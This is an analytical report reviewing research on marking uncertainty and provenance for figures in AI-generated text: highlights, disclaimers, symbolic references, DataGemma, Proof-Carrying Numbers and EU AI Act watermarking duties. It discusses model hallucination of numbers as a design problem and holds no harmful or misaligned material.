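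The result for orange highlights is still striking, because people had labeled the facts by hand and the marks were almost perfectly accurate. Readers who rejected everything in orange should have done very well. Some may have taken the highlights for emphasis, which is how highlighters are usually used, or accepted a statement because they remembered reading it. The study can't separate these explanations, but it does show that accurate uncertainty scores aren't enough to ensure that readers judge statements correctly.

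Perfect labels also make the alternatives look better than they would be in practice. Removing the fifth of claims with the highest SpanUQ scores would delete almost as many correct claims as wrong ones, and leave nearly half the errors in text that now looks free of them. People who saw the shortened biographies trusted the AI more, which was appropriate because every error had been removed, but would be less appropriate with so many left.

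An AI system can make a figure vaguer by rounding it or giving a range, but it needs a way to determine how vague the figure should be. Bing's operating margin for Gap would still have been wrong after rounding, while "below 10%" would have been true but useless for comparing Gap with a competitor. In the experiment, the researchers knew the right answers and corrected the vague sentences by hand.

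### General disclaimers

The simplest way to express uncertainty is a fixed line such as "AI can make mistakes", which needs no score and no code for readers to learn. But the line is the same beside a sourced value and a fabricated one, so it can't help readers tell them apart and, at best, makes them check more of both.

It may not do even that. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (2024), Metzger, Miller and colleagues tested a disclaimer with 594 people who read a conversation with a mock chatbot. Telling them beforehand that the chatbot could be wrong had no significant effect on their trust, whereas an authoritative tone raised it. (Villavicencio and colleagues cite this study as evidence that disclaimers reduce over-trust, which is the opposite of its main result.)

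A disclaimer did somewhat better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), by Bo, Wan and Anderson. They had 400 people answer logic or estimation questions before and after seeing an AI's advice, and tested a disclaimer, uncertainty highlights and advice that left the final answer implicit. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding *when* to rely on the AI. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, the highlights reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

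Warnings may be less effective when they appear on every answer. In the screenshot experiment, every medical answer ended by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional, whether it gave the right dose or five times that amount. People who see the same sentence under every answer have good reason to stop reading it. A hedge that appears on only some answers is easier to notice, which may be why it changed behavior in the trial of medical questions.

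### What people prefer and what makes them accurate

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, asked 208 IBM employees to compare designs for marking uncertainty in AI answers. In one experiment, 104 of them saw a question about Beyoncé's films, a source and an answer that was about half wrong. The designs colored every phrase from red to green, colored only the doubtful parts, or printed a score beside each part. Each design also had a version that marked single terms instead of phrases. The other 104 saw a medical or workplace question.

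People liked color on every phrase best in both experiments. Average trust rose with that design, from 2.63 to 3.31 out of seven in one experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the other. People said it made the answer easier to check, but the improvement was significant only in the first experiment. Scores on single terms did worst in the second experiment, where one participant said the numbers made the text hard to read.

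People who had thought the answer accurate tended to trust it less after seeing the marks, while the others tended to trust it more. Do and colleagues see this as a sign that the marks help people adjust their trust. It could be partly a statistical artifact, because people with extreme first ratings tend to give more moderate ones the next time. Everyone also saw the unmarked version first. Most importantly, the researchers asked participants how easy checking felt but didn't test whether they found the errors. The scores were based on errors the researchers already knew about, so participants were judging a better system than anyone can yet build.

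The table compares preference with performance across the trials. Unless it states otherwise, the comparison is with unmarked answers.

| Trial and mark | What people thought of it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues, color on every phrase | Preferred it and trusted the AI more | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues, personal hedges | Less willing to use the AI | 72.8% against 63.9%, significant |
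| Vasconcelos and colleagues, likely edits | No reliable preference for the tool | 50.0% against 38.3%, not significant |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, shaded words | No significant difference | 64.8% against 65.7%, not significant |
| Do and Geyer, wrong facts highlighted | No significant difference | 66% against 78%, not significant |
| Mei and colleagues, U-Lens against simple labels | Lower workload, more support | 72.5% against 62.5%, not significant |

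Personal hedges produced the only significant gain in accuracy in this table, but people liked the hedging AI less, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". A company that let users choose its design would probably end up with the colored phrases and no hedges. Colored phrases may also improve accuracy, but none of these trials has shown it.

The small trials don't rule out useful effects. A gain of 10 or 12 points would matter a great deal in practice, and trials with 18 or 30 people can easily miss it. The experiment with shaded words was larger, with 48 people per group, but it used uncalibrated scores from a small model on questions that people struggled to check. That makes it a fair test of shading words by raw token probability, a method the earlier work on code had already given reason to doubt. It is a poor test of using a good score to mark a few figures, which the favorable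 search experiment came closer to testing.

A rough calculation suggests that readers' reactions to hedges limit the benefit more than SpanUQ's score does. If the claims it scores as most uncertain were hedged, the hedges would mark 102 wrong claims and 98 right ones in every 1,000. Accuracy would rise by only about half a percentage point if people responded as they did to personal hedges in the medical trial, but by nearly 6 points if they recognized every marked error and became no less accurate on the marked claims that were right.

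Most of these trials also used an AI that was wrong about half the time. Better models make errors rarer, which changes what a mark means. SpanUQ's marks fell on about 55% of wrong claims and 12% of right ones. If 5% of claims were wrong and those rates stayed the same, the share of marks on real errors would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.55}{0.05 \times 0.55 + 0.95 \times 0.12} \approx 0.19$$

so about four marks in five would be false alarms. Someone who checked ten marked figures and found eight of them correct might reasonably stop checking.

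## Marking where each figure came from

Confidence marks rely on an estimate that is often wrong. A provenance mark doesn't need one, because software that copies a figure from a database into an answer can record the database and row it came from.

Marking where a figure came from only works for figures that software outside the model has handled. A developer could ask the model to label each figure as copied, calculated or recalled, but the labels would also be generated text, so the model could invent an operating margin and label it "copied".

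Provenance marks usually go on figures with a known source, so a fabricated value stands out by having no mark. But a correct value that the model recalled from training, such as the year of Gap's founding, has no mark either. A missing mark means that nobody has traced the figure, not that the figure is wrong.

### From a source list to a checked number

| Design | What it connects | What the reader still has to do |
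|---|---|---|
| Source list under the answer | The whole answer to several documents | Work out which document has the figure, find it and compare |
| Citation on each claim | A sentence to a document | Find the figure and compare |
| Link from each table cell | One value to one passage or data field | Click and compare |
| Value inserted or checked by software | One value to one data field | Make sure it is the right field |

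If an answer contains ten figures and lists four annual reports underneath, a reader may have to search all four to check one figure. A citation on each claim narrows the search to one report, and a link from a table cell can lead to the exact line. But in all three designs, the model may have written the figure itself, so the link can be correct even when the number doesn't match the source. Citations can raise trust even when they don't support the claim, so a link beside a mismatched number may do more harm than no link.

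Spreadsheets have long recorded how a figure was calculated. Anyone who clicks on a cell containing the formula "=B4-B5" can see its inputs, which the bankers' blue and black colors can't show. An AI tool that types the result as a plain number omits this record, even if it did the subtraction correctly.

### Letting software fill in the value

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method in which a model receives data as a list of named fields and writes references to those fields instead of their values. A simple program then replaces each reference with the value. In a report on a basketball game, for example, it might replace a reference to the visiting team's city with "Portland". The screen highlights each inserted value, and readers can hold the mouse over it to see which field it came from.

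The model can still refer to the wrong field. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games, and 99.8% were right for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. They also tried adding the references afterwards, with a simple search of the finished text for values that appeared in the data. Only 35% of those references were right for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4, presumably because many fields in a basketball table hold the same small numbers.

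Even if 99.5% of references are correct, a report with 40 of them has about an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong one, assuming mistakes are independent.

On 32 questions about companies' finances, writing in references also reduced the share of acceptable answers, from 94% to 66% for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, and from 94% to 88% for GPT-4. GPT-4's share fell only to 91% when it wrote an ordinary answer first and then converted it. Both models are now old, and the drop would probably be smaller with current ones.

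### DataGemma and what followed it

*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods Google tried in DataGemma for connecting a model to official statistics. Both used Data Commons, Google's collection of public data from organizations such as the United Nations and national census bureaus.

In one version, Google trained its Gemma models to write a plain-English query beside each statistic. A program then ran the query and showed the value from Data Commons next to the model's own number, with the source in a footnote. Wherever Data Commons returned a value, the researchers checked both that value and the model's number.

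| | Smaller model (366 statistics) | Larger model (114 statistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons value right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own value right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The official value was right far more often than the model's, but about 40% of the official values were still not the right answer. Most of these errors came from the program that interpreted the queries, which sometimes returned a related statistic when Data Commons lacked the one the model needed. Each of these values was copied faithfully from a respectable source, so marking it "Data Commons" would have been accurate even though the reader still had the wrong number.

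Showing two numbers side by side also leaves the reader to choose between them. With the larger model, only the Data Commons value was right 49% of the time, and only the model's value was right 7% of the time, so the official value was more likely to be right but still not reliable. Only 23% to 24% of the models' queries got any response, mainly because Data Commons didn't have the data.

The other version fetched whole tables first and gave them to a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write from. Gemini copied about 99% of the figures correctly. Without the tables, it gave far fewer figures and got 39% of them right. But only 72% to 76% of the conclusions it drew from the tables were accurate. In one case it took a median age of 35 as a sign that a place had many young professionals and families, which the data didn't show. A provenance mark on the 35 would have been correct, but it could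 easily have made the rest of the sentence seem supported too.

Google released DataGemma as an early version for researchers, and Google DeepMind's *Generate answers with real data* still describes models based on Gemma 2, from 2024. In September 2025, Google released a server that lets any AI agent, not only DataGemma, request Data Commons figures through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) gives a tool for searching health financing data as the server's first use. Google has hosted the server since February 2026, so developers no longer have to install it, according to *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026).

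Shah presents the server as a way to give users sourced information and reduce hallucinations, but neither announcement describes marking individual figures. The application that displays the answer determines whether a reader can tell a retrieved value from one the model generated. DataGemma's footnotes were more informative on this point than a server that only supplies the data.

### How Proof-Carrying Numbers checks a figure

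Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes to control the display instead of the model. Aivin Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, argues that a model may retrieve the right value and still write a different one, so a separate program should compare the two before the reader sees the answer. The protocol has four steps:

1. A program retrieves the data and gives each value an ID. The value, its ID and its description together form a "claim", which includes the indicator, the country or company, the date and the unit.
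2. The model writes its answer and puts each figure inside a tag with the ID of the claim it came from.
3. A checker looks up the ID and compares the model's figure with the stored value under a rule chosen in advance.
4. The display marks the figure as verified if it passes and adds a warning if it fails. A figure without a tag, which Solatorio calls "bare", gets no mark.

If *x* is the model's figure and *v* is the stored value, in the same unit, the main rules are

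$$\text{exact:}\quad x = v$$

$$\text{rounded to } d \text{ decimals:}\quad \text{round}_d(x) = \text{round}_d(v)$$

$$\text{tolerance:}\quad |x - v| \leq \max(\delta,\ \rho|v|)$$

where δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a proportion of the value. The tolerance rule also requires a word such as "about" next to the figure. Another rule allows changes of scale, so that 4.04 billion matches 4,040 million.

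Solatorio's example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024, which the World Bank's database gives as 5.69201612823412%. The table shows what the checker would do with a correct figure, a rounded one and two wrong ones if the model tagged each with the right ID.

| Model's figure | Exact rule | One decimal | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69201612823412% | Verified | Verified | Verified |
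| 5.7% | Warning | Verified | Verified |
| 6.0% | Warning | Warning | Verified |
| 6.4% | Warning | Warning | Verified |

The exact rule flags figures that any economist would accept. For example, in Solatorio's own demonstration, the model wrote 5.69% and the display showed a warning to check it. An exact rule suits drug doses but would produce many false alarms on economic data.

The whole-number rule has the opposite problem. Solatorio first gives 6% as an example of a model misstating growth of 5.7%, then later verifies 6% under this rule. That is defensible, since 6% is a fair rounding. But the formula rounds *both* numbers, so 6.4% passes too, although its decimal is wrong. A better rule would round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the model displays:

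$$x = \text{round}_d(v)$$

Then 6%, 5.7% and 5.69% would pass, while 6.0% and 6.4% would fail. The checker would catch false precision as well as wrong values.

The tolerance rule covers looser wording. With a 5% margin, any approximate figure from about 5.41% to 5.98% would pass, so "about 5.9%" would get a mark, but a plain "5.9%" would not.

The display places the marks, so a model can't get a figure marked by typing a check mark or the word "verified". A figure with an invented ID also fails the check. Solatorio proves that a verified figure always matches some claim under the rule, and that a stricter rule never verifies a figure that a looser one would reject. Both results follow almost directly from how the checker works, so they are dependable but narrow.

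Solatorio considers symbolic references weaker than this because a fabricated number can still appear in text that has them. That is true of numbers the model types itself, but a value that software inserts from a field always matches the field, so it doesn't need checking. Checking is more useful when the model needs to round a figure or work it into a sentence.

The protocol depends on the model to tag its figures. Suppose an answer has ten figures, eight from the database and two fabricated. If the model tags only six of the eight, four figures are unmarked, and two of those came from the database. Readers who discover this may stop treating a missing mark as a warning. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged figures reasonably often, but gives no rates and reports no study of how readers react to the marks.

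### Four hard cases

The four examples below use figures from earlier in the report and assume that the company's accounts are available as data fields.

| Problem | Link from the cell | Value inserted by software | Value checked by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source has 3.9%, the answer has 5.9% | The reader has to click and compare | Can't happen | Warning |
| 1.3 points, calculated from two margins | Links to both margins, at best | Software can do the subtraction | No mark |
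| 55%, copied from a faulty report | No warning | No warning | Verified |
| A table pasted into another document | The link may survive | Usually loses its reference | Usually loses its check |

Insertion and checking work best when a model uses the right source but gives the wrong value. They would also have stopped Bing's 5.9% operating margin, but not its 37.4% gross margin. If a model wrote that Gap's *adjusted* gross margin was 37.4% and tagged the figure with the ID of the unadjusted margin, the checker would verify it, because its rules compare values and units but not descriptions. For the same reason, the checker in Solatorio's demonstration could not flag the model's statement that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the data the model had retrieved didn't describe the figure as a projection.

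In a table, software could prevent many of these errors by taking the row and column headings from the same database fields as the values. A heading would read "Gross margin, unadjusted" because that is the field's name in the database, and the model would only choose which fields to include. This would make the errors easier to prevent in tables than in sentences, where the model has to write the words around each number.

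Calculated figures need a record of the formula as well as the inputs. Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't cover them yet, though Solatorio suggests repeating the calculation from verified values. SymGen lets a model write a calculation into its text, so software can work out the 1.3 points and keep the links to both margins. The model can still use the wrong formula, even when the inputs and arithmetic are correct. If sales rise from $4 billion to $5 billion, dividing the increase by the old figure gives 25%, but dividing it by the new one gives 20%.

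On school arithmetic problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 got 75% right when it used SymGen to hand the arithmetic to software, and 64% when it did the sums in ordinary text. Many of the remaining errors came from setting up the problem in a plausible but incorrect way. A reader who can see "(5 − 4) / 5" might spot such a mistake, but would have little reason to question a 20% that came with only two good citations.

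None of the designs in the table catches an error that was already in the source. KPMG's withdrawn report gave 55% as the share of chief executives who put AI first, though the firm's own survey found 71%. The 55% also appeared in press coverage, and a tool that looked it up in either place would have copied it accurately and marked it as sourced. Solatorio states that the protocol guarantees that a figure matches the chosen source, not that it is true. Digital signatures, which Solatorio offers as an extension, could prove that KPMG published the 55% and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was right.

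If a publisher corrects a figure, software can use the mark to find every answer that used the old value, provided the record includes the ID and date. Nobody can do that for a number the model recalled from training.

Pasting a table into a slide or report usually keeps the numbers but may drop the hidden tags. If the check mark is kept as an ordinary character, the result can be worse, because anyone can change the number beside it and leave the mark in place. A safer export would put the source, field and date in a visible column. Many people would delete that column to save space, but they would know they had removed it.

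### Whether readers use the links

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen's highlights with 60 people, who each compared four basketball summaries with tables of statistics. The researchers had put an error in some of the summaries by swapping one reference for another with a similar value. With the highlights, people took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no more likely to find the errors.

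The researchers paid people extra for correct answers, so participants had good reason to check carefully even without help. Faster checking might matter more to someone who otherwise wouldn't check at all, but this study can't show that.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed links with 26 researchers at NASA. Their program split an AI's answers and four papers on Mars exploration into claims and matched them. For each answer, it showed which claims had no support and which of the papers' claims were left out. Participants edited one AI-written draft of about 300 words with PaperTrail and another with ordinary source citations.

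| | Source citations | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail lowered trust in the model but had no significant effect on reliance, which the researchers measured as

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

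after removing very common words. If someone made 40 changes to a draft of 150 words without altering its length, their reliance would be 0.73.

People may have been too rushed to act on their doubts. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and over half the participants mentioned a lack of time. Some also found the system very slow, and one admitted relying on the AI more because they had so little time to check it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a complicated interface distracted participants from editing, and that the interface's openness may have made the system as a whole seem more trustworthy.

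The measure of reliance also calls for caution, because someone who checked every claim and found the draft sound would leave it alone and score as fully reliant. The study didn't measure whether the edited texts were more accurate, and with 26 people it would usually miss a change in reliance smaller than about half a standard deviation. Some of the fall in trust may reflect PaperTrail's clumsier design, since people who found an interface easier to use also tended to trust the model more, with a correlation of over 0.7 for both interfaces.

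The two studies give a modest reason to prefer small marks to detailed panels. SymGen's highlights saved time by taking readers to the right field, while PaperTrail gave them more to read and made the system harder to use. Neither study showed that readers caught more errors, which is a reason to let software do as much of the comparison as it can.

### Why "made by AI" is a different kind of label

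In AI policy, "provenance" also commonly refers to whether a person or a machine made a piece of content. Content credentials, under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are records attached to a file and signed so that later tampering is detectable. Under the EU's code of practice, such a record states whether AI generated or altered the content, according to Compliance Hub. A PDF of Bing's table could carry a valid credential, which would cover the invented $0.42 in earnings per share in the same way as the correct $4.04 billion in sales.

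The European Union now requires labels of this kind by law. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and to make the content detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 under an amending law, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

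The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list three other duties in Article 50. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Organizations that use AI to recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell the people concerned. Organizations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made or altered them. None of the four duties requires anyone to show which figures in a text have a source.

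AI-generated text needs no public disclosure if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A firm could therefore publish a report like KPMG's without a visible label, even if it checked the report badly. The marking duty for providers has a narrower exception, for tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote.

The Commission hasn't found any one technique that meets the Act's standards by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so providers have to combine several. About 190 organizations had signed the voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Search Engine Journal lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the part for providers.

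Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to machine-readable marks on output from new Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August. For text, Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), the method slightly influences the model's choices among plausible next tokens, which leaves a statistical pattern that software can detect.

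A pattern like this can't mark a single table cell. When a model copies 37.4%, only one next digit is plausible at each step, so the watermark can influence almost nothing. An invented figure allows more choice, but a few digits are far too short for a reliable pattern. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking can reduce the quality of very short texts. The watermark also carries no identifying information, so it can't name a source.

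Metadata can hold more detail. The code includes an optional measure on provenance information. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, interprets the code as encouraging publishers who want to add richer metadata to put it in C2PA records. In principle, a publisher could include a source for every figure there, but the required mark only has to show that AI generated or altered the content.

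A label for AI-made text is also a poor guide to which figures are wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by people could get an AI mark if a company used Claude just to tidy it up. Every number in that release might come from audited accounts. Accenture blamed people for the errors in its agriculture paper. If that is right, the misplaced 99.1% for detecting cocoa disease could have appeared in a document with no AI mark.
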